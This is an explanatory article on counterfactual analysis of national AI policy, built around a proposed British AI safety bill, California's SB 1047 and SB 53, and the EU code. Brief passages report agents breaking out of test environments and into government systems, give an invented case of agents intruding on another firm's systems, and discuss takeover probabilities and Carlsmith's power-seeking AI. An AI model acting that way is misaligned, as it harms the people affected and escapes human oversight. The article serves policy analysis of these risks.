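# Counterfactual scenario analysis of national action on AI risk

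## What an estimate of national leverage claims

Counterfactual scenario analysis estimates how much one country's decision changes a risk. An analyst describes one future in which a government takes a certain step and another in which it does not, then compares how likely the bad outcome is in each. In AI policy, an analyst might ask whether a law on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) passed by a country such as the United Kingdom would make a catastrophe less likely, and by how much.

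Britain is a middle power, a country with economic or diplomatic weight that is neither the United States nor China. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access a model or halt its deployment. The committee's MPs want a bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the proposed regulator could demand independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend services. The MPs also note that firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside the reach of British law, develop most of the most advanced models.

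So the bill might change very little. It might also change a good deal, if the big American companies would rather accept British inspections than leave the British market, or if other governments copied the law. Nobody can settle this by reading the bill, and waiting will not fully settle it either, because at most one of the two futures being compared, with the bill or without it, will happen. If ministers bring in a weaker law instead, neither will. A drug trial can compare a treated group with an untreated one, but there is only one Britain to observe. Even observing the future that does happen would reveal only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how probable it was.

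### The formula

The counterfactual effect of an action is a difference between two probabilities:

P(R | do(a₀)) − P(R | do(a))

P is probability, here the degree of belief that the analyst's evidence supports. R is the bad outcome happening before a set date, such as an AI-related catastrophe that kills at least a million people before 2040. The letter a is the national action, a specific step by one government with a date and a scope, and a₀ is its absence. The vertical bar means "given". The expression do(...), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means supposing that somebody brings the action about, as opposed to merely learning that it happened.

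The effect is the probability of the catastrophe without the action minus the probability with it, so a positive result means that the action reduces the risk. Suppose the probability is 10% without the British bill and 9.6% with it. The effect is then 0.10 − 0.096 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the bill would prevent 4,000 deaths in expectation, and governments pass laws for much smaller benefits. If the bill instead drove a company to move its riskiest work to a country with no rules, the probability with the bill might be 10.3%. The effect would then be −0.3 percentage points, meaning that the bill increased the risk.

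The term a₀ stands for the baseline, which is the future that would follow if Britain did not act. It includes whatever the US and Chinese governments and the companies would do in that case.

No action can remove more risk than there is, so the size of an effect depends heavily on the analyst's baseline estimate of the risk. Suppose two people agree on how the bill would work and that it would remove 4% of the risk, but one puts the baseline probability at 1% and the other at 30% (both invented figures). The first gets an effect of 0.04 percentage points and the second gets 1.2, thirty times as much, even though they agree on what Britain's bill would do. An estimate given only as "a 4% reduction" hides this difference, so readers also need to know the baseline.

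Leverage here means the size of the counterfactual effect that one country can have on a stated risk. The claim "Britain has leverage over AI" is therefore too vague to assess without an outcome and a time span.

### Forecasts, rankings and stories

People often offer something else in place of such an estimate, and a forecast is the easiest substitute to find. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, believes but is not certain that "on the current course" AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This warning gives a minister a reason to worry but no reason to prefer one bill to another, since it could be correct even if nothing Britain did made any difference.

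A numerical forecast can still mislead, because forecasters usually allow for the chance that the government will act. In the invented example above, the risk is 10% without the bill and 9.6% with it. If the bill has an even chance of passing, and its passage would give no other information about the risk, an honest forecaster will say 9.8%. An official who mistakes that figure for the risk without the bill and subtracts 9.6% will conclude that the bill lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, when it actually lowers it by 0.4.

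An estimate of national leverage has to name something a government can actually do and show that doing it would change the risk. Rankings of national power record what each country has, which bears on leverage but does not measure it. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes the AI world as bipolar and counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. Taiwan is not in that count, yet one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Even TSMC's position does not show what the Taiwanese government could make the company do. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the supply chain into 137 positions. It links companies with Swiss headquarters to nine of these positions, but activity on Swiss soil to only one. Vietnamese firms account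 for one position, and activity on Vietnamese territory for four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a headquarters nor a factory establishes by itself that the government is in control.

Scenarios probably cause the most confusion, because the method is itself called scenario analysis. A war game or a story set in 2035 may achieve its purpose just by making officials think of something they had overlooked. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) takes a more orderly approach, defining four possible worlds by the speed of progress at the frontier and the gap between the best systems and the cheap alternatives. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast, the gap is large, and the United States has both the incentive and the capacity to keep the best systems to itself. The paper presents the four worlds as a guide to the range of possibilities,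 and they are useful for that. But they differ in their technology, so subtracting the risk in one from the risk in another gives the effect of, say, faster progress, not of anything a government chose. To estimate the effect of a government's action, the analyst has to compare the risk with and without that action in the same world.

### Which actions, and which risks

The actions that analysts examine fall into six kinds:

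- Rules for domestic developers bind companies that build AI on the government's own territory, as the proposed British power to pause high-risk training would.
- Market-access rules make foreign companies meet conditions before they sell in the country; the landmark attempt, as Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, sees it, is the European Union's AI Act.
- Export controls keep chips, machinery or the use of models from foreigners: Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts how an American order of June 2026 told the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and how the company, which could not check nationality in real time, suspended both for everyone until the government lifted the controls.
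- Treaties and looser agreements commit several governments at once, and Britain hopes that the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027.
- Research funding pays for testing and safety work, on which Britain already outspends a much richer country: the Associated Press puts the annual budget of the American counterpart to the AI Security Institute at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British one.
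- Protection at home makes a country harder to hurt whatever developers elsewhere do, and the British plans that Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes include better cyber defence.

The outcome R also takes several forms. Loss of control means AI systems act against human direction and people fail to stop them. The British MPs point to agents that have already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Misuse means people deliberately do harm with AI. The MPs cite the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in AI for biological weapons. Conflict means AI leads states into war or makes a war worse, for instance because one government fears that a rival's lead will become permanent. Concentration of power means a company, a government or a small group uses AI to escape the checks on its power.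 Segal suggests that laboratories with superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every field) could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power.

One action can push two of these risks in opposite directions. An export control that keeps a dangerous model away from terrorists may also alarm a rival government, and an estimate that covers only misuse will miss that effect. Much of the writing on middle powers is also easy to misapply, because it concerns an outcome other than catastrophe. Brookings worries that dependence on American or Chinese AI will turn into subordination, and it proposes that middle powers pool money, data and purchasing to keep some capacity of their own. That may be good advice, but it isn't evidence about catastrophe, and a country that built more powerful models to become independent could conceivably add to the risk of losing control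 of one.

### Who asks, and why now

Governments make estimates of this sort whenever they choose one policy over another, though they seldom write them down. The British committee thinks ministers should decide which risks society accepts and the AI Security Institute should supply the technical evidence. Think tanks make many of the arguments about what a given country could do. Funders want to know where a grant would achieve most, and some pay for the groundwork. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors and the MacArthur Foundation, for example, both supported the project behind Liu and Turobov's report. Campaigners have to decide which capitals to work in. Leicht describes AI safety organisations that have promoted laws in the EU and the UK, lobbied middle powers to make Washington and even Beijing take the risks more seriously, and sought signatories for a treaty. He thinks all this work rests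 on the hypothesis that middle powers can be used to influence American AI development, and that this hypothesis is becoming untenable. The hypothesis is a claim about a counterfactual effect, whether or not anyone attaches a number to it. Campaigners who have spent years in Brussels will hope the effect is large, and a government that would rather not legislate will hope it is small, so there is good reason to make both write down what they expect to happen with and without the action.

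The question is pressing in late 2026 because so few countries build the technology. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea, with one each from the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong. The count comes from a hand-picked list that keeps growing. South Korea's science ministry has since reported 59, 35 and eight for the top three, which leaves their order unchanged. Compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems, is even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* concludes that middle powers do not control whether or how AI gets built.

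Their governments have spoken up anyway. In September 2026, 22 leaders, none of them American or Chinese, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, common standards, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Britain did not sign, though it has made AI the main focus of its year chairing the G20. In the same month President Trump, whose country is home to most of the companies concerned, posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Applying the formula here would mean estimating whether the 22 signatures changed the probability of any outcome.

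### The working parts

An analyst estimating the British bill's effect would first fix the action, the baseline and the outcome measure, which is the quantity to compare between the two futures. The analyst would then break the path by which the bill could prevent the catastrophe into steps that can be checked: the regulator gets access to a model, finds the danger, and has the power to make the company hold the model back. Next, the analyst would estimate how other countries and companies would respond, and the offset, which is the share of the direct effect that those responses undo. If the bill works only when other governments pass similar laws, the analyst also has to decide how much of the joint effect to attribute to Britain.

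Once the steps are clear, the analyst assigns probabilities using experts, prediction markets or their own judgement. Someone who gives a number earlier may be answering a different question. The analyst then repeats the comparison in several scenarios, since a law that takes three years to set up a regulator may matter if AI progress is slow but come too late if it is fast. Finally, the analyst tests the estimate, relying largely on intermediate steps, such as whether the regulator ever got its access, because no one can observe the outcome both with and without the national action.

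## Choosing the action, the baseline and the outcome

The choices of action, baseline and outcome look like preliminaries, but they can change the size of the answer several times over.

### What the government does

"The country regulates AI" is too vague to use in the formula, because AI bills can differ widely even within one jurisdiction. California's legislature, for example, passed a frontier AI bill in 2024 and a very different one in 2025. California is a state, but most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters there. The governor vetoed the 2024 bill, SB 1047, which contained prohibitions on deployment, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that SB 1047's audits would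 have been annual and independent, that companies would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and that penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing involved for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

SB 53, which became law in 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a company had spent a hypothetical $200 million on computing for a model, its first violation could have cost $20 million under SB 1047, twenty times the maximum under SB 53. Both bills fit the phrase "California regulates AI", but an estimate of one bill's effects would not apply to the other.

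An adequate description of the action therefore gives its date, scope and enforcement. The date matters because a law may take years to have any effect. If the outcome is a catastrophe before 2030 and a new British regulator opens in 2029, the regulator has at most a year to prevent it. SB 53 requires only "large frontier developers" to publish a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that these are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year, so a small company with a dangerous model would be exempt. Only California's attorney general can enforce the law by seeking penalties, according to *Compliance in a Global AI Market* by the law firm Freshfields.

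A law as applied can also differ a good deal from the law as passed. Large developers in California must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but according to the law firm ZwillGen they can do so in a system card or model card, which describes a model and its testing. It says they may also redact the card to protect trade secrets or security. A company that already published such cards may have had to change little. The law might still matter later by stopping the company from dropping the practice when a competitor does. ZwillGen also mentions a duty to send a state office the risk assessments for models a company uses internally, which the public would not otherwise hear about.

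Stanford Law School concludes that SB 53 provides disclosure of intentions, but that catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* is more favorable and treats the disclosures as a way to build the evidence for later regulation. An analyst who looks only at the next two years will almost automatically side with Stanford, because the later regulation won't have arrived by then.

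An estimate can include the chance that a law will not be enforced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the British bill would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points if the regulator used its powers and by 0.05 if it did not, and that there is a 30% chance it would use them. The expected reduction is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.19 percentage points. An estimate based only on the bill's text would be 0.5, because it assumes that the regulator uses its powers.

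### Four baselines

Analysts commonly use one of four baselines, often without saying which. The invented figures below show how the estimated effect of the same disclosure law could change with the baseline.

| Baseline | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 4.0% | 3.8% | 0.2 points |
| Present trends continue | 10.0% | 9.5% | 0.5 points |
| The next most likely policy | 9.7% | 9.5% | 0.2 points |
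| Others act anyway | 9.2% | 9.1% | 0.1 points |

A "nothing changes" baseline assumes that today's AI models and laws stay as they are. It is easy to describe but nearly always wrong for AI, because the models will improve whether or not the country legislates. A "present trends continue" baseline assumes that the technology advances at its recent pace and nobody adopts a new policy. This baseline usually makes the law look most useful, because the danger grows and nobody else deals with it.

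A government that drops a bill rarely does nothing. It may negotiate a voluntary agreement or pass a weaker law, and under the "next most likely policy" baseline the analyst compares the bill with that substitute. The risk with the law is still 9.5% in the table, because the law would replace the substitute. Under the "others act anyway" baseline, foreign governments or the companies take similar steps. Those steps lower the risk both with and without the law, so the law reduces it by less.

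Historians know the last possibility well. Levy's *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015) recounts the political scientist Frank Harvey's argument that the United States would probably have gone to war with Iraq even if Al Gore had won the presidency, though many people believe otherwise. Replacement can also be partial. Zhao's *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* describes a book by Peter Bowler on a world without Darwin, in which theories of evolution appear anyway but natural selection plays a smaller part in them.

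The baseline in the formula should include both the substitute policy and the actions of others, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose the government would do nothing else, and there is a 40% chance that others act anyway. With the figures in the table, the effect is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 points. This assumes that the country's decision does not change the 40%. If other governments would legislate only because this one had, their laws belong in the future with the action and add to its effect. Estimates of the effect of American limits on chip exports depend on a similar judgement about the chips China would otherwise have had.

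### What growth in the baseline does: the ozone layer

Research on the ozone layer provides one of the clearest examples of a trend baseline. In the 1970s chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial gases, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase them out. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated these gases and others like them, and production grew by 3% a year. Their model linked the chemistry of the atmosphere to its temperature and winds, so a loss of ozone could alter the circulation, which in turn altered the ozone.

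In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then collapses to almost nothing within five years. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that burns skin have more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

The 3% growth rate is an assumption, and the estimated benefit of regulation depends heavily on it. Between 2020 and 2065, growth of 3% a year multiplies annual production by 3.8, compared with 1.6 at 1% and 9 at 5%. Ozone loss is not proportional to production, so the 67% can't be scaled by these factors. But slower growth could delay the tropical collapse until after 2065, which would make the benefit measured in that year much smaller.

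Even with the growth rate settled, the 67% is a loss relative to 1980, not the effect of the Montreal Protocol. That effect would be the difference between the ozone losses in the unregulated and regulated worlds in the same year. The baseline also excludes all regulation, including the bans on CFC spray cans that several countries imposed before the treaty. And it assumes that governments would have let production keep growing for decades as they watched the ozone disappear, which is hard to believe. Newman and colleagues give good evidence of how much damage unregulated CFCs could have done, but a country that wanted to know what its own signature achieved would need a different baseline.

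### Rewriting as little as possible

The standard tests in political science for whether a counterfactual deserves to be taken seriously are the six in Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), which Virmajoki's *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (2020) discusses. The analyst should specify clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow. The principles connecting the two should be consistent with each other and with the change. The change should alter as few well-established historical facts as possible. The connecting principles should also agree with established theory, agree with established statistics, and have further implications that researchers can check against the real world.

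Tetlock and Belkin wrote about the past, but most of this carries over to the future. Clarity is harder to achieve than it sounds. Levy points out that "Archduke Franz Ferdinand is not assassinated in 1914" could mean that the gunman missed, that he killed the archduke's wife instead, or that nobody tried, and Austria might have reacted differently to each. Similarly, "Britain does not pass the bill" could mean that ministers ran out of time or that Parliament rejected it after a public fight, which might make other governments hesitate to try a similar bill.

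Under the minimal-rewrite rule, a counterfactual should change as little of history as possible. Changing the winner of the American election of 2000 takes a few hundred votes in Florida. Making the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 takes so many other changes that, as Levy argues, nobody could then tell whether democracy was what prevented the Cold War. In AI policy, SB 1047 offers a small rewrite, since it would have become law if the governor had signed it. Supposing that the world had taken AI safety seriously from 2015 would require so many changes that it would raise the same problem as the Soviet example.

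For a decision not yet made, the rule means changing the country's choice and letting everything else run as expected. Levy quotes the historian Niall Ferguson's advice to study only alternatives that people at the time considered. For a government, those would be the options ministers are considering. Virmajoki objects that a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause, but accepts that it is harder to assess because there may be no real case to compare it with.

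The other test that matters most here is cotenability, Tetlock and Belkin's term for whether the assumed change is consistent with everything else the analyst holds true. In their example, the economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railways. He based this partly on the assumption that Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine earlier. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a theory of invention that predicts cars fifty years early should also predict railways.

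Virmajoki thinks this kind of objection can go too far. We can ask what would have happened if a car had hit a wall at 40 km/h instead of 100 without explaining why the driver slowed down. Likewise, the do(...) in the formula lets the analyst suppose the national action without explaining it. The analyst still has to justify the other assumptions. For instance, an analyst who supposes that European governments gave up regulating AI under American pressure should not also assume that Canada and Japan would have stepped in, unless there is some reason why the same pressure would not work on them.

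### The European code after California

Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. How much that chapter reduces risk depends partly on what California already requires of the same companies.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared rules for frontier AI and found that they share requirements to disclose safety protocols, assess dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. Both the code and SB 53 set deadlines for reporting incidents according to severity. California usually allows 15 days, but Freshfields adds that a company has only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The firm describes SB 53 as narrower than the AI Act but overlapping with it on transparency,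 governance and incident reporting.

Some invented numbers illustrate how this affects the estimate. Suppose the risk is 10% with neither set of rules, 9.5% with the code alone, 9.6% with SB 53 alone, and 9.5% with both. The code then reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points against a baseline without SB 53, but the same code reduces it by only 0.1 points against a baseline that includes SB 53.

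Leicht makes this argument without numbers. He calls the safety and security chapter a very effective tool for implementing the Act, but he is unsure how much its transparency adds to SB 53 and doubts that the gain justified the effort. Even the 0.1 is too high if a company that found a provision burdensome would enlist the American government to help it avoid compliance, as he expects.

The real figure depends on whether the code covers what SB 53 leaves out. The gaps Stanford Law School lists include the lack of any prohibition on deployment and the lack of real-time monitoring. Disclosing the same safety plan again would add very little, since anyone in Brussels can already read the Californian disclosure on the company's website. Confidential incident reports could add more, because a report to a Californian office does not automatically reach a European regulator.

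The EU published the code in July 2025, about two months before California's governor signed SB 53. If the code made the Californian bill easier to pass, for example because companies had already agreed to do much of what the bill required, then SB 53 is partly an effect of the code and does not belong wholly in its baseline. The legislative record might settle whether this happened, but the two texts cannot. Congress could also weaken the baseline by replacing the state laws with a weaker federal one, in which case the code would again add more.

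### A pause that a company had already begun

Companies sometimes do voluntarily what a law would have forced them to do. Suppose that one of four leading developers discovers that its AI agents have broken into another firm's systems, and responds by pausing one kind of training for two weeks. At the same moment a government is considering an order that would make all four developers pause that kind of training. (The developers, the incident and the order are all invented.)

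The order would stop less than it appeared to, by an amount that depends on its length and scope. If a week counts the same at each of the four companies, a two-week order covers eight company-weeks. The first developer would have paused for two weeks anyway, so the order adds only six company-weeks and loses a quarter of its apparent effect. A 26-week order covers 104 company-weeks and adds 102. An order that covered all training would lose a smaller share of its effect, because the first developer had paused only part of its training.

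A voluntary pause is weaker than a legal one in that the company can end it whenever it likes. The company can also widen it. If a second incident led the developer to stop all training of its best models, an analyst would need to replace a baseline written a month earlier. For the years ahead, the baseline should give some probability to a company pausing after an incident and some to it not pausing.

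Cotenability matters here too. Some companies may pause because they expect legislation if they do not. An analyst who assumes that no government was ever going to act cannot also assume a pause meant to prevent legislation. The pause in the example would probably still have happened, since the developer had its own alarming incident to respond to, but a pause announced the week before a parliamentary vote might not have.

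### Which outcome to compare

The absolute reduction in risk is the difference between the two probabilities, as in the formula. The relative reduction is that difference divided by the baseline probability. In an invented example, one law lowers a risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, and another lowers a different risk from 8% to 7.6%. The relative reduction is 50% for the first law and 5% for the second, but the second prevents four times as many catastrophes in expectation. Campaigners like to use relative figures for rare risks because they sound more impressive.

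Relative effects tend to carry over from one baseline to another better than absolute effects do, because a safeguard that blocks a certain share of attacks may block a similar share whether attacks are common or rare. Weighing a safeguard against its costs requires the absolute effect.

The analyst must also say whose risk the outcome covers. A British law that lowered the probability of a catastrophe killing 800 million people by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 80,000 deaths in expectation. Britain has a little under 1% of the world's people, so if the deaths fell evenly across the world, only about 700 of those prevented would be in Britain. A minister who counted only British lives would therefore put the law's benefit at less than a hundredth of its worldwide total.

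Protection at home can have the opposite problem. Better British cyber defences might halve the chance of a successful attack on Britain but leave the worldwide total unchanged, because the attackers pick another country. They might also make other countries safer. Leicht, who wants middle powers to invest in defence against misuse, expects positive spillovers. For example, other countries could copy a defensive tool. An estimate of British risk alone cannot show whether the defences protected other countries or diverted attacks to them.

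Delay and prevention are the easiest outcomes to confuse, because by a fixed date they can look identical. Suppose the catastrophe has a constant hazard λ, meaning a steady rate at which it threatens to happen in any year, given that it has not happened yet. The probability that it happens within T years is then

1 − exp(−λT)

where exp is the exponential function. With an invented hazard of 0.02, or about 2% a year, the probability over ten years is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18.1%. Now compare a pause that removes the hazard completely for two years, after which it returns to 0.02, with a safeguard that permanently cuts the hazard by a fifth, to 0.016.

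| | Within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 18.1% | 86.5% |
| Two-year pause | 14.8% | 85.9% |
| Permanent cut of a fifth | 14.8% | 79.8% |

After ten years the pause and the safeguard give the same probability, because eight years at 0.02 and ten years at 0.016 both give λT = 0.16. After a hundred years the pause has lowered the probability by about 0.6 percentage points and the safeguard by 6.7. A funder who looked only at the ten-year figures would have no reason to prefer the safeguard.

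Delay still has value. Two more years of life for everyone is a large benefit, and the probability of an outcome by a fixed date can miss it entirely. If researchers also used the two years to find safeguards that cut the later hazard by a tenth, the hundred-year probability would fall to 82.9%, 3.6 points below the figure for no action. But companies might stockpile chips during the pause and train faster afterwards, which could eliminate even the ten-year benefit.

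Assuming a constant hazard simplifies the calculation but probably describes AI risk poorly. The yearly risk may rise as systems become more capable or fall as people learn to control them. If most of the danger lies in one stage of development, a pause delays that stage, and the estimated risk by 2040 will fall a lot or hardly at all depending on whether the delay moves the stage past 2040. Estimating the risk by a second, later date takes little extra work and shows how much the result depends on the choice of date.

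### Baselines of convenience

An analyst can make almost any policy look strong or useless by choosing the right baseline. Levy warns of "counterfactuals of convenience", which people construct to support the history or politics they already prefer. This bias need not be deliberate. In *Counterfactual History* (2015), Tetlock describes asking experts in the early 1990s whether the Soviet Union would still have existed without Ronald Reagan's presidency. Conservatives tended to think it would and liberals did not, and the answers tracked ideology so closely that the question could have been used in a test of political views. Tetlock compares this to running experiments in which "you always get to invent the data in the control group."

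The remedy is to report the effect against at least two baselines, including the one a critic of the policy would choose. Levy similarly wants analysts to test a counterfactual explicitly against its competitors. For the European code, analysts would report an effect of 0.5 points without SB 53 and 0.1 points with it. Supporters and critics could then investigate what companies actually disclose in California instead of arguing about the code in general.

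## Breaking the path from action to risk into steps

A minister who says that a law "would help" is guessing that it covers the right companies, that they will comply, and that its requirements will work. Analysts estimate each of these separately, so that a critic can dispute one estimate without rejecting the rest.

### The chain

For a law that binds companies, the basic form is

effect = baseline risk × share × compliance × effectiveness × (1 − offset)

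The share is the fraction of the baseline risk that comes from actors the country can regulate, such as companies that train models on its territory or want to sell there. Compliance is the fraction of that risk that comes from companies that obey. Effectiveness is the fraction of the obedient companies' risk that the required measure removes. The last factor is one minus the offset, which is the fraction of this reduction that other countries and companies undo.

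Suppose a law makes developers test their models for dangerous abilities and hold back any that fail. With invented numbers, the effect is

10% × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.9 percentage points

so the law lowers the risk from 10% to 9.1%.

Each factor has to be a fraction of risk, not of companies. If four out of five companies obey but the fifth is careless and creates half of the risk, compliance is 0.5, not 0.8, and the effect drops to 0.56 points.

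An analyst can also split a factor into smaller steps. For the test to work, the regulator has to get access to the model (say 0.8), find the danger (0.75) and make the company hold the model back (0.5). Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.3. Someone who thinks no regulator would dare stop a launch can now object to the 0.5. The offset can exceed 1, which means the responses undo more than the law achieved and the effect is negative.

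### How wide the range is

The table gives low and high values, also invented, for each factor except the baseline risk. The last column shows the effect when only that factor changes.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.54 to 1.26 |
| Compliance | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.07 |
| Effectiveness | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.30 to 1.50 |
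| 1 − offset | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.60 to 1.14 |
| All four together | | | | 0.08 to 3.2 |

Effectiveness matters most here, so an analyst with extra time should use it to find out how well the tests work. When all four factors vary together, the highest result is roughly forty times the lowest.

That range overstates the uncertainty if the factors are independent, because the result reaches the bottom only when all four are low at once. If each factor had a one-in-ten chance of being as low as its low value, all four would be that low once in ten thousand times. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a value for each factor from a probability distribution, multiplying the values, and repeating the process thousands of times. If every value between low and high is equally likely, about nine in ten results fall between 0.25 and 1.6 points, a roughly sixfold range.

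The factors may well not be independent, though. A government that underfunds its regulator will probably get both poor compliance and poor testing. If all four factors rose and fell together, the results would again spread across the whole fortyfold range. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models assume independence with little justification. Modelling the connections is laborious, since ten quantities have 45 pairs.

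A wide range of estimates can still be enough to choose between two laws. Jackson and colleagues point out that models can give different estimates of the damage and still rank the same intervention as best. For example, if two bills act on the same risk, doubling the baseline risk doubles the effect of both, so the same bill still has the larger effect.

### Diagrams and risk models

A causal diagram shows each quantity as a box and each direct influence as an arrow. The chain above is a single line, but a diagram can also show branches and common causes. For example, if a technology is more dangerous than people thought, it may cause alarming incidents that lead governments to legislate, and it may also cause a catastrophe later. The danger is then a confounder, meaning that it affects both whether a government acts and what happens afterward. It could make disasters more common where there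 are laws, even if the laws work. To apply do(...) to the diagram, the analyst sets the value of the "law" box directly and deletes the arrows leading into it.

Engineers have used similar diagrams for decades. Jackson and colleagues recount that the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure and works forward, branching on whether each safeguard holds. Both methods suit reactors better than AI, because engineers can list a reactor's parts but nobody can list everything that a general-purpose AI system might do.

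*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of this kind with probabilities attached. The analyst defines the variables, draws the links, gives each variable a probability for every combination of its direct causes, and checks the result for accuracy. Evidence about one variable can then update the probabilities of others. But a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also cannot contain loops, which are common in policy because companies respond to laws and governments respond to companies.

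*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Experts estimate a range for each quantity, first without AI and then with it, and a simulation combines the ranges. The method measures how much AI adds to the risk, but an analyst could also use it to estimate the effect of a law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The total is $20 million a year. If a rule requiring AI companies to check who their customers are halved the number of groups, the yearly damage would fall by $10 million.

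### Models with a policy inside

Few models of catastrophic AI risk include a government's choice as a variable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes regulation that the United States could adopt alone, and its worked example does include such a choice. In the example, the danger lies in the progress from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If companies make that progress at full speed, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%. If outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance is about 40%. The difference of 35 percentage points is large, but the group offers the figures only "for the sake of example" and does not derive them from a chain of steps.

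The economist Gan (2026) has since built a model around these figures in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. It treats policy as a rule for how a laboratory divides its compute among customers, research that makes AI models more capable, and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous. Gan chose the parameters to reproduce the 75% and the 40%, so the model cannot confirm either number.

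In the model, the answer also depends on how productive safety research is. Gan considers a rule that caps the monthly risk at about 1% and limits development to 30 months so that a rival does not catch up. Without protection, the final AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take at least 17 months even if the laboratory spent all its compute on safety. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, it would take at least 34 months, and no policy could meet both limits. One of Gan's policies leaves a risk of 8% instead of 75%, but it also requires safety research to reach a minimum productivity, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

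The starting figures are also uncertain. For the same scenario, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives ranges of 25% to 75% at full speed and 10% to 40% under the cap. If the two lower figures are right, the cap reduces the risk by 15 points instead of 35.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known breakdown of AI risk into steps is older than any of these models. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power over people will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Each probability in the table assumes the earlier steps have happened.

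| Step | Probability | Where a national policy could enter |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | Limits on large training runs |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Liability for damage |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Money for safety research |
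| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Testing, and powers to stop a deployment |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | Emergency powers to shut systems down |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None obvious |

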